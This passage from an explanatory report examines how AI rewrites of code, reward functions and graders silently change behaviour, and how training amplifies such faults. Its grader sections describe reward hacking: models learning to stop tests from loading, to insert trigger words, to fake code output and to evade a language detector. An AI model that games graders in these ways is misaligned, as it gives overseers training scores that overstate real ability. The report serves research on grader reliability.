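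Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, tested eight frontier models on much larger jobs. Each of the 20 tasks required an agent to move an entire open-source project to a different programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software does. The agents had between 6 and 30 hours per task. With various settings for how much effort the models put into reasoning, this gave 520 runs:

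| Requirement | Runs remaining |
|---|---|
| Attempted the task | 520 |
| Genuinely replaced the old technology | 340 |
| Also passed every fixed check | 88 |
| Also survived six agents looking for differences | 28 |

Agents had to actually migrate the project, because otherwise they could get full marks by returning it unchanged. A model checked this by reading the old and new code and judging whether the old technology was gone. Thirty runs passed every behavioural check without completing the migration.

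For the fixed checks, Hong and colleagues recorded what the original software did and required the new version to do the same. There were 130,118 checks, or about 6,500 per task, and a run failed if it missed even one. Of the 340 genuine migrations, 58% passed at least 99% of their checks but only 26% passed them all, and 18 runs missed exactly one.

Different models often failed the same check. On one web application, four models each passed all but one of 21,769 checks, and all four failed the same one. Their rewrites left out the original's redirect from `/` to `/#/`, which would break existing bookmarks and shared links. On PyCryptodome, a cryptography package for Python, five models left the package's description empty, so its public page would have been blank. Comparing rewrites from several models may therefore miss a change that all of them make.

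Six other coding agents then examined the 88 migrations with perfect scores. Each agent had access to the old and new code and an hour to find something that the original did and the migration didn't. It had to demonstrate the difference with a repeatable test that passed on the original and failed on the migration. The agents found counterexamples for 60 of the 88 migrations, in a median time of 17 minutes.

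Those 60 migrations are the best evidence here that silent changes can survive extensive testing. They had passed thousands of checks, yet another model could find a difference in less time than most people would need to read the code. Build-system migrations did especially badly, with agents finding differences in 28 of the 34 that reached this stage. Hong and colleagues suggest that these migrations pass the fixed tests more easily because they leave the product's own code mostly alone, and that their differences lie elsewhere.

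None of these rates can be applied to rewriting a single reward function. A repository has thousands of behaviours to preserve, so small risks add up. If each of 6,500 checks had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, a migration would pass them all only about 52% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a very careful rewriter could still fail about half of these tasks. A twelve-line reward function has far fewer places to go wrong, so the results for short programs are a better guide, though those programs weren't reward functions either.

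### Percentages that measure something else

Several other studies report percentages that are easy to mistake for rates of changed behaviour. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026), a separate benchmark despite the similar name, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on only 39.4% of compound refactorings, which combine several restructuring steps. Success required the agent to carry out the particular restructuring requested, so a run that preserved the program's behaviour but restructured it in some other way would count as a failure.

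Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, examined 1,455 rewrites of Java files and put 93.8% of them in their high-risk category. That label mostly reflects changes to things other files might depend on, such as a public method or an imported library. Their tool found a broken caller, meaning code elsewhere that could no longer use the rewritten file properly, in only 7.3% of cases, and flagged possible changes in behaviour in 19.9%. Targeted tests gave conclusive results for only 65 rewrites, and 60 of those passed, including 50 labelled high-risk. Waseem and colleagues therefore treat the label as a reason to review a rewrite, not as proof that it is wrong.

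Other figures can make rewrites look safer than they are. In *REFINE* (2026), most rewrites by GPT-5.5 and other recent models kept the original's public method signatures, exception handling and conditional statements. These checks compare the structure of the code without running it, and *REFINE* warns that they don't prove equivalence. For example, a rewrite can keep every `if` statement but change "more than" to "at least" inside one of them.

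### What the failures have in common

Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026), in *RefactorAssist*, give the most detailed breakdown of why rewrites fail. They used StarCoder2, an openly available code model, to refactor Java code from ten projects, and then classified 300 of the rewrites that failed to compile or failed a test:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood context or invented code | 24.3% |
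| Incorrect or inconsistent renaming | 15.3% |
| Added functionality or variables | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | 11.3% |
| Syntax and structural errors | 9.7% |
| Edge cases not handled | 9.0% |
| Incorrect types | 8.7% |
| Variables outside their scope | 8.0% |

One of the researchers classified the sample by hand, and the results agreed well with GPT-4's classification (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78).

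Many of these failures are easy to detect, because a Java program with a missing bracket or an unknown variable won't compile. Cordeiro and colleagues raised the pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3% with simple mechanical repairs alone, such as restoring imports that the model had deleted. These repairs fixed more than a third of the failing rewrites.

Unhandled edge cases account for 9% of the failures in the sample, but they probably make up a much larger share of the changes that nobody detects. The sample includes only failures that the compiler or the tests caught, and tests tend to concentrate on ordinary inputs. The same bias affects repair. Feeding the errors back to the model for up to ten rounds raised the pass rate to 93.4%, but an edge case that no test covers produces no error to feed back.

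Some edge-case failures presumably happen because the model drops a guard, such as the special case for zero tests in the pass-rate pair. Dristi and Dwyer's simplification prompt asked for code with less redundancy, and a guard that does nothing on ordinary inputs can easily look redundant. None of these studies counted dropped guards, however. The 9% category doesn't separate them from other mishandled edge cases, and Dristi and Dwyer leave the analysis of causes to future work.

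Models can also be careful about such cases. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated a short Python function into Rust and matched the original on all 57 checks. It mentioned the empty array, a negative length and an array without zeros. In another task, Claude Sonnet 5 was supposed to make an XML parser faster, but it added so many protective checks that the program ran 10% slower. The parser's behaviour still passed every check.

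### Behaviour that the original code never mentions

Translation can also lose behaviour that comes from the original language, as with integer division in Python and Java. Hong and colleagues give a less familiar example from go-yaml, a library that reads YAML, a text format common in configuration files. The original library is in the language Go, and the task was to rewrite it in Zig. Consider this value in a file:

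`2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z`

The value is a date and time with a comma before the fractions of a second. Go's standard function for reading times accepts a comma there as well as a full stop, so the original library treats the value as a time. The Zig version treats it as ordinary text and gives no error message, so a program that uses the library gets text where it used to get a time. Someone translating the library's Go code line by line would not see the comma rule, because it is inside Go's own time function.

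More feedback reduces translation errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *ForTress* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 translated scientific programs from Fortran into Python. A testing program ran both versions and reported every failure and numerical mismatch so the model could revise its work. The final translations still contained seven failing routine calls across two benchmarks, and on two other benchmarks the results didn't reliably agree with the Fortran. The numbers had to match to the last bit, which is a strict standard.

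A framework, the ready-made code on which an application is built, can also supply behaviour that the application's authors never wrote down. Hong and colleagues' example is ChartMuseum, a server for storing software packages, which the agents had to move from one Go web framework, Gin, to another, chi. The server accepts uploads in two forms. A client can send the file alone or wrap it in a web form, and the server uses a line in the request called the Content-Type header to decide which kind it has received. For a form, the header normally looks like this:

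`multipart/form-data; boundary=abc`

The server only needs the part before the semicolon. The original cuts the header at the first space or semicolon, while the migrated version cuts it only at the semicolon. Both get `multipart/form-data` from the normal header. But suppose a client puts an extra space before the semicolon:

`multipart/form-data ; boundary=abc`

The original still gets `multipart/form-data`, but the migrated version gets the same text with a trailing space. That no longer matches, so the migrated version passes the request to the code that expects a file on its own. The rule about spaces came from Gin, and the people who wrote the fixed checks didn't know it existed.

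Reward functions depend on outside code in the same way. In the pass-rate pair, f and g differ on skipped tests, which come from the test framework and appear in neither formula. A grader may also rely on a library to decide whether "1,5" is a number or whether two dates are equal. Comparing the old and new source line by line won't reveal a difference in such a rule if neither contains it, but running both versions on an input where the rule matters will.

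## How reward functions and graders are rewritten, and what training does with the change

A fault that rarely shows up matters more in a reward function than in an ordinary program, because training can make it show up often. AI systems also rewrite reward functions more often than most other code. In robotics research, they revise the same reward function dozens of times in a row, and no one has to read the intermediate versions.

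### The automated reward-design loop

A simulated robot rewarded only for opening a cabinet may never earn the reward, since random movements seldom open the door. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, such as moving the hand closer to the handle. Researchers call this reward shaping, and doing it well takes expertise and many attempts.

In 2023, Eureka, a system from the chip company NVIDIA, gave this work to a language model. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe its method, which later systems still broadly follow. One round goes like this:

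1. The model reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, which shows what the reward can measure, such as positions and speeds.
2. It writes a batch of candidate reward functions in Python.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses each candidate to train a policy, the program that controls the robot.
4. A task score that a person defined in advance, such as the success rate, measures how well each policy does the job.
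5. The model receives the most promising candidates, with statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes the next batch.

Newer systems differ mainly in how they organise the rewriting. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all earlier versions of the reward function in a tree and gives the model five kinds of instruction for producing the next one. The first is to "modify the structure of the reward function, such as adding or removing a component". The second is to change only the components' weights. The other three are to borrow parts from high-scoring versions, to reason from the history of the current version, and to write something unlike the existing versions.

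*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward into named modules, each with a short specification of its inputs and intended function. The model can add or delete a module, change a module's code without changing its specification, or replace both. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three roles. An Explorer proposes unusual rewards, an Evolver combines successful ones, and a Guardian makes cautious changes, such as rescaling, "while preserving the core task logic of the original reward function".

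R²E describes a Guardian rewrite as one that keeps the reward function's meaning, but it selects reward functions by task score. A new reward function enters a pool of the five best if its policy scores higher than the worst one there, so a rewrite that changed the core logic and scored well would get in. MLREF discards versions whose policies score too far below the best so far, and when several surviving versions contain a module of the same name, it keeps the one that performed best. A module called "distance to target" could therefore come to measure something else, as long as the robot did better.

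RF-Agent has one step that deals with meaning. The model writes an explanation before it writes the code, and the two may no longer match after, for instance, the model repairs a crash. A later step makes them consistent again, but it doesn't compare the new code with the version it replaced.

These loops work well as measured by task scores. Chang and colleagues compare several of them on six robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 1 matches the result from the reward functions the benchmark's designers wrote. Eureka averages 1.46, RF-Agent 2.15 and R²E 2.49. More than half of R²E's total comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, but R²E still averages about 1.36 on the other five.

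### When a task score is a good enough guard

Strictly speaking, these loops don't cause silent semantic changes, because nobody asked for the reward to keep its meaning. They search for a reward that works better, and only the task score has to stay fixed. This protects against faults like the one in the pass-rate pair, where the shortened formula gives full marks when there are no tests. A policy that collected such a reward without doing the task would get a poor task score, and the loop would drop the reward function. Chang and colleagues also keep the task score away from the training algorithm, so the policy can't learn to inflate it directly.

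The protection covers only what the score measures. For one simulated walking robot, the score is forward speed. Suppose its reward increases with speed and includes a penalty for joint strain. If a mutation removes the penalty and the robot runs faster, the new version survives, even though a real robot's joints would soon wear out. An average score can also hide a change that matters only in rare situations.

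A score is a weaker check on a reward function when the model writes both. Cardenoso and Caarls designed LEARN-Opt to work this way because a good score can be as hard to define as a good reward. The model derives its own measures of success from a description of the task and uses them to rank candidate reward functions. The best ones matched or beat Eureka's, though the average candidate failed. But if the model misreads the task, the reward and the score can share the mistake and agree with each other despite it.

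Teams that train language models with a grader often have no score separate from the grader's. The share of tests passed, for example, may be both the number that training increases and the number that the team reports. If an assistant rewrites the formula for that share, both numbers change. The team could regain an independent score by keeping the old grader and using it to mark a sample of the trained model's answers.

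### Common faults in AI-written rewards

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when a model writes shaping rewards. Most of its tests use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards.

Two faults were common. One was reward flooding, in which the agent can keep collecting shaping reward without finishing the task. The other was a misunderstanding of the environment's interface, in which the code interprets the environment's output incorrectly. A third fault, shaping too weak to affect the agent, was rarer and harder to identify.

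A very small edit can cause flooding. Suppose the reward pays a single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key, so the code has to remember whether it has already paid:

`if carrying and not paid:`

If a rewrite shortens this to `if carrying:`, the agent gets 0.2 on every step while it holds the key, or 20 over 100 steps. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, the agent does better by standing still with the key. Both versions give 0.2 on the step when the agent picks up the key, so a test of that step would not reveal the change.

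Wang and colleagues look for such faults with a short training run of 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, they suspect flooding. The model then receives its old code, the measurements and a warning, and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times. On DoorKey-8×8, agents trained without a shaping reward succeeded in 2.3% of episodes, and agents trained on the refined rewards in 97.6%. On a similar task, KeyCorridor, the success rate was 31.2% with the model's first attempt and 86.7% after refinement, with large differences between runs.

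The DoorKey result shows that a good shaping reward can make a nearly impossible task easy. It is weaker evidence about the diagnosis, because the 2.3% figure is for agents with no AI-written reward. Putting a fixed list of common faults in the prompt, without warnings from the particular run, recovered much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues also compared refined rewards with first attempts written from equally detailed instructions, using three models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

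Their other measurements are more worrying for anyone who accepts a rewritten reward function without reading it. On DoorKey-8×8, the success rate varied little when they trained again on the same reward function (a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but widely when they asked the model for a new one (47.5 points). An even split between total failure and total success would give 50 points, so most of the reward functions must have either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely.

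An AI-written reward can also be worse than none. On LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, the average success rate was 64.4% without shaping, 38.2% with the model's first attempt and 54.4% after refinement. The results varied a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. On a smaller DoorKey grid, which agents solved 99.8% of the time without shaping, the first attempt reduced success to 85.3%, and refinement brought it back to 99.7%.

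### A refactoring that reversed the reward

The clearest example of a rewrite accidentally changing a reward is a human error. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to continue texts in ways that human raters liked. While refactoring their code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that raters liked least. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the error only when training had finished.

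The output was fluent because of a second error. Training of this kind usually maximises

r − βK,

where r is the reward, K measures how far the model has moved from the model it started as, and β sets how much that movement costs. K is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the penalty βK keeps the text close to normal language. If the refactoring had reversed the sign of the whole expression and nothing else, training would have maximised βK − r. The model would then have earned reward for moving away from normal language, and the result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty presumably cancelled out, leaving −r − βK, which favours the worst-rated text in good English.

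A reversed sign should be easy to catch, since it changes the reward of almost every text. Running the old and new code on a single example would have revealed it. Training raised no error because a reversed reward is still a valid number.

The same project also had a problem that involved no rewrite. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters preferred summaries with sentences copied wholesale from the original, so the models learned to copy. Comparing old and new code would not have helped, because the code worked as intended.

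### How training amplifies a rare fault

The expression r − βK also makes it possible to calculate what a much smaller fault would do. Its best possible solution has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, with β = 0.1, a reward of 1 multiplies an outcome's probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

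Take the pass-rate pair and a hard programming task. Before training, the model solves the task once in 10,000 attempts. Once in 1,000 attempts, it submits a program that stops the test framework from collecting any tests. In all other attempts, every test fails. The original formula, f, gives the empty result 0, and the rewritten formula, g, gives it 1:

| Outcome | Before training | After training on f | After training on g |
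|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.01% | 69% | 9% |
| No tests collected | 0.1% | 0.03% | 87% |
| Failed | 99.89% | 31% | 4% |

Under g, a solution and an empty result earn the same reward, so training multiplies their frequencies by the same factor. Empty results remain ten times as common as solutions, as they were before training.

The rewritten formula would also look better on the training curve, where the average reward reaches 0.96 under g and only 0.69 under f. A quick trial before training would not reliably reveal the problem either, because there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts by the untrained model would include no empty results.

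On easier tasks, the same fault stays small. The table below keeps the starting rate of empty results at 0.1% and changes only how often the model solves the task before training:

| Solved before training | No tests collected, after training on g |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 87% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

So the damage depends on how common empty results are compared with real solutions, and it is worst on the tasks where the model has most to learn.

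A stronger penalty limits the fault but also limits learning. With β = 1, empty results on the hard task rise only to 0.27%, and solutions rise only to 0.03%.

Real training differs from this calculation. It may stop long before the optimum, and some current methods have no KL penalty. Rare outcomes also have to occur before training can reinforce them. If the model makes eight attempts at the hard task, the chance that at least one is empty is only 0.8%. The calculation also treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. If it learns to stop the tests from loading on hard tasks, it may start doing so on easy ones.

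### Random and systematic errors

Some experiments suggest that training can tolerate a very inaccurate grader. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grader errors and explain why. Suppose a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, and that these errors are random. A wrong answer then earns a on average, a right answer earns 1 − b, and the difference is

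J = 1 − a − b.

As long as J is above 0, right answers earn more reward on average than wrong ones, and in theory training still improves the model, only more slowly. A grader that accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.2. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

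Errors in a rewritten grader are likely to be systematic rather than random. The grader is usually ordinary code, so it gives the same wrong mark every time the same case comes up. Because these errors depend on the answer, a model can learn to produce the answers that trigger them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted two kinds of fault in a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors only slowed learning. The other fault made the grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, and its working was mostly sound. Performance improved but stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct grader in the figures that Gupta and Joshi give. When the word was "python", performance fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python-like code, which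 it couldn't run, and make up the output.

Further tests with short phrases suggested that the outcome depended mostly on how often the model used the phrase before training and whether its answers were better or worse than average when it did. Among phrases that went with worse answers, common ones led to collapse, while rarer ones tended to disappear.

This result may not be reassuring about g on the hard task, even though an attempt that stops the tests from loading is rare and always wrong. The models in this experiment started out solving about 20% of the problems, so they got plenty of reward from correct answers. The experiment is therefore closer to the easier rows of the second table than to the hard task, where the model finds ten empty results for every solution.

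A smaller fault in a grader can also do more damage than a larger one. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the grader accept wrong answers within a set margin above or below the right one, and learning stalled at a mediocre level. When they allowed errors in only one direction, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. A useful measure of the distance between two reward functions therefore can't just count the answers they score differently.

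Strengthening a grader usually does less harm than weakening it. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the grader rejected every answer it identified as English. One model switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before, but later. The other evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

Stricter grading can also hurt training, though. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based grader that wrongly rejected some correct answers led to a final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after the researchers repaired those rejections. If a grader rejects every answer in a subject, the model can't learn that subject from it.

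### Planted bugs and naturally weak tests

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted typical bugs in small graders and generated wrong answers to see which answers the graders would accept. The mathematics grader accepted 83% of them, the tool-call grader 87% and the code grader 56%. Stricter versions accepted none of the same answers.

Ray also added the checks one at a time, so the results show what errors a grader could let through if a simplification removed them. With every check in place, the tool-call grader accepted none of 500 wrong calls. Without the rule that a reply must contain only the call, it accepted 62. Without the check for duplicate fields as well, it accepted 124. In the code grader, removing the time limit and the check on the function's name made no difference on the test cases, but a time limit is still useful when a program never finishes.

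Ray then ran a search that repeatedly kept and varied the answer templates with the highest rewards. With the faulty mathematics grader, the average reward rose to 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 15% of the answers. When the strict grader provided the reward, the average reward was 0.76 and it accepted 76% of the answers. The faulty grader again made training look more successful, as g does in the worked example.

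These results show how easily a search can find a planted fault, but they give little evidence of how often real graders have one. The tasks were toy problems, and the training involved no language model. Ray also tested a widely used open-source grader, math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the expected value appeared somewhere in the text but not in the form that Ray's stricter rules require, so whether this is a bug depends on what the grader should accept.

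A more realistic experiment found much less damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to solve 250 short Python problems. One group earned reward for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance. The original tests have systematic errors because they accept the same wrong programs every time.

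The models that trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward but were hardly worse at solving new problems. After 400 training steps, the gap on new problems was 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Throughout training, around 15% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded failed the larger set of tests. Zhang checked all of these programs and confirmed that about half were wrong. Others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the larger set. Experiments with two other small models gave similar results.

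Part of the explanation is the same as in the worked example. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training doesn't favor either. The ratio between them stays roughly what it was at the start, and in this case right programs were far more common. Zhang's training had no KL penalty, so the formula above doesn't describe it exactly, but this part of the reasoning still applies.

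The kind of fault probably matters as well. The weak tests accepted different wrong programs on different problems, and the programs looked like honest attempts. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. The model therefore had no single trick to learn, whereas under g it could learn to stop the tests from loading, which would work on every problem.

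Zhang's result also gives little evidence about whether weak tests can do serious harm. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and training raised their scores on new problems of the same kind by only two or three points, whichever tests it used, so there was little learning for weak tests to undermine.

Where a single trick works everywhere, the results look more like those of the hard task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a language model as the judge, in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed. Most of these ended in empty answers, which became fixed within about 170 steps. In another example, Zhao and colleagues found that their model produced only openers such as "Thought process:" in a training run.

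Gupta and Joshi discuss the claim that an imperfect grader is good enough and the seemingly conflicting claim that noisy rewards are destructive. The first comes from experiments with random errors, and the second from training on wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate, and experiments by Egashira and colleagues support this well.

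Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. So it isn't clear how well these patterns hold for the largest models now in use.

### Whether an AI rewrite has already caused this harm

None of these studies documents an AI system rewriting a working reward function, changing its meaning without anyone noticing, and damaging a training run as a result. That sequence is an inference from separate findings: AI rewrites have changed the behaviour of short programs, a human refactoring reversed a reward during training, and models have learned to exploit faulty graders.

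Two findings come close. Claude Haiku's shaping rewards made agents worse on LavaGap, but the model was writing a new reward and had no original to preserve. In a study of programming benchmarks that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to repair graders that accepted wrong programs. The new tests were defective 61.9% of the time because they rejected the benchmark's own correct solution. Here an AI system did change the meaning of a real grader, but it made the grader stricter, and the study checked the tests without training a model on them.

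A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a model to simplify a set of working graders, train one group of models on the originals and another on the rewrites, and score both groups with the original graders. Zhang's study already uses this design, but with two sets of tests instead of a grader and its rewrite. The problems should include some that the models being trained can hardly ever solve, since the harm should be greatest there, going by the worked example.

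## When two reward functions count as the same

Changing a reward function's output on a few rare inputs can ruin training, but changing it on every input may be harmless. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an AI assistant rewrites it to give 100 and 20. The two graders are not behaviourally equivalent, since they give different scores to every answer. But both rank right answers above wrong ones, and a model that scores highest under one also scores highest under the other.

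Requiring two reward functions to give equal numbers is therefore too strict. They count as the same if the same behaviour earns the most reward under both, and several kinds of change to the numbers don't affect which behaviour that is.

### Rescaling and shifting

Reinforcement learning maximises the return, the sum of the rewards an agent collects. A reward that arrives after t steps is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, as happened in OpenAI's refactoring accident.

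Even positive rescaling can matter if the training formula contains a term besides the reward. When training maximises r − βK, multiplying r by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 10. In the earlier worked example, that was the difference between 0.27% and 87% empty results.

Adding a constant to every reward is safe if all attempts have the same number of steps or if they all go on forever, but not if the agent's behaviour determines when an attempt ends. In that case, a positive constant rewards the agent for delay, much as the faulty key bonus did in the earlier DoorKey example.

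### Potential shaping

A less obvious change that keeps the best policy is potential shaping:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γφ(s') − φ(s).

R is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s'. The potential φ gives each state a number, which designers usually choose to reflect how promising the state is. The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back.

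Take three states, Start, Key and Goal, with potentials 1, 2 and 0, and let γ be 0.9. Moving from Start to Key adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to the reward. Moving from Key to Goal adds 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Here are the added terms for four routes, after discounting:

| Route | Added terms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start, Key, Goal | 0.8 − 1.8 | −1 |
| Start, Start, Key, Goal | −0.1 + 0.72 − 1.62 | −1 |
| Start, Key, Key, Goal | 0.8 − 0.18 − 1.62 | −1 |
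| Start, Key, Start, Key, Goal | 0.8 − 0.99 + 0.648 − 1.458 | −1 |

The total is the same every time because arriving in a state adds its potential, and the next step subtracts it with the same discount. Only the potential of the first state is left over, because the agent never arrived in it. Every route therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of routes doesn't change. Even an agent that holds the key forever ends up with −1. By contrast, no later step subtracts the faulty DoorKey bonus.

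Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping and positive scaling never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other change can make a worse policy the best one, unless we know enough about the environment to rule that out. They showed that some well-known bugs in reward shaping come from bonuses that are not potential shaping.

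The proof has conditions that a rewrite can easily break, including one about how an episode ends. If the episode ends when the agent falls into lava, and the lava has a potential of 5, the step that would have subtracted the 5 never happens. An agent that reaches the lava in two steps keeps 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. Programs avoid this by giving every final state a potential of 0, but a rewrite meant to simplify the code might remove that special case.

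The potential must also depend only on the state. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies a potential that scores a language-model agent's own predictions. That potential changes as the agent learns, so the proof does not apply.

The proof covers only which policy is best, not how easily training finds it. An assistant could be right that a shaping term is mathematically redundant and remove it, and the next training run could still fail.

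### Rewards normalised within a group of answers

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the reward function scores each one. Training then uses the advantage of each answer,

(r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Answers with positive advantages become more likely.

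Suppose a rewrite turns every reward r into ar + b, with a above 0. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so a and b cancel and the advantages stay the same. *SetGRPO* (2026) applied such changes to stored groups of answers and likewise found no systematic effect on the updates. According to *ViRA* (2026), a and b can even differ between questions. The grader that gives 100 and 20 instead of 1 and 0 would therefore make no difference.

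When a grader marks a whole answer at once, there is no path along which potentials could cancel, so positive rescaling and adding a constant are the only changes that are always safe. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, for a single choice, two scoring functions give the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, only if one equals *a* times the other plus *b*, where *a* is positive. The two pass-rate formulas don't meet this condition. They agree when every test passes and when one of four fails, which forces *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, but they disagree when a test is skipped.

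Normalisation also makes some small changes matter more. Suppose all 12 answers in a group deserve full marks, but a rounding error in the rewrite gives one of them 0.999. Under the formula in *ViRA*, that answer gets an advantage of −3.3 and the others get +0.3, the same as if it had scored 0. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards.

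Rescaling one part of a reward can also change which answer scores higher. Suppose the reward is correctness plus style, answer A scores 0.9 + 0.2, and answer B scores 0.5 + 0.4. A wins by 1.1 to 0.9. If a rewrite changes the style scale from 0–1 to 0–10, B wins by 4.5 to 2.9. *MO-GRPO* proves that such reversals can happen, and normalising the total does not prevent them.

### The EPIC distance

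Checking for exact sameness gives only a yes or a no. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), designed to measure how far apart two reward functions are without counting differences in scale or potential shaping.

Until then, researchers had mostly trained a policy on a reward and watched what it did. This is slow and can hide errors. If a user ranks three places A, B, C but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A either way. The mistake shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

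EPIC has two steps. The first puts each reward function into a standard, or canonical, form that removes any potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

E stands for an average over randomly drawn states S and S' and a random action A. The three terms inside it are the average reward for leaving s', the average reward for leaving s, and the average reward overall. To see that shaping drops out, put the added term from the three-state example through the formula. For the move from Start to Key, with all states equally likely, we get

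0.8 − 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.

The second step samples transitions (s, a, s') from a chosen coverage distribution, computes both canonical rewards for each, and finds the correlation ρ between them. The distance is the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Positive rescaling and shifts don't change correlation, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.7 between unrelated rewards and 1 between a reward and its sign-reversed version.

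Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound on regret, which here means how much of the original reward we lose by following the best policy for the rewrite instead of the best policy for the original:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the typical size of the original reward (its root mean square over the coverage distribution). K must be large enough that neither of the two best policies makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution samples it. If either policy often makes transitions that the distribution rarely samples, K is very large and the bound is weak.

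An experiment in the same paper shows how much the measured distance between two reward functions depends on the transitions used to compute it. An agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and a reward function called Mirage matches the true one except near a distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 with transitions from an expert, which never goes near the spot. But the policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, while one trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Only a mixture of random and expert behaviour, which reached the spot often enough, gave a large distance, 0.397.

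Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make the measure fail, and for the reward functions they learned from data, small distances did go with good policies. But a rewrite with one mishandled edge case looks more like Mirage, because it matches the original nearly everywhere and gives too much reward in one place.

### One wrong outcome in 1,000

The distance can be small even when the sample includes every possible answer. Suppose a model must choose one of 1,000 answers. The original grader gives 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. The rewritten grader gives the same marks, except that it also gives 1 to one wrong answer. We compare the two graders on all 1,000 answers, weighted equally.

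With a single state, the canonical form only subtracts a constant, so the distance depends on the plain correlation. The covariance of the two sets of marks is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.501 = 0.2495. Both standard deviations are almost exactly 0.5, so the correlation is 0.2495 / 0.25 = 0.998, and the distance is √(0.002 / 2), or about 0.03.

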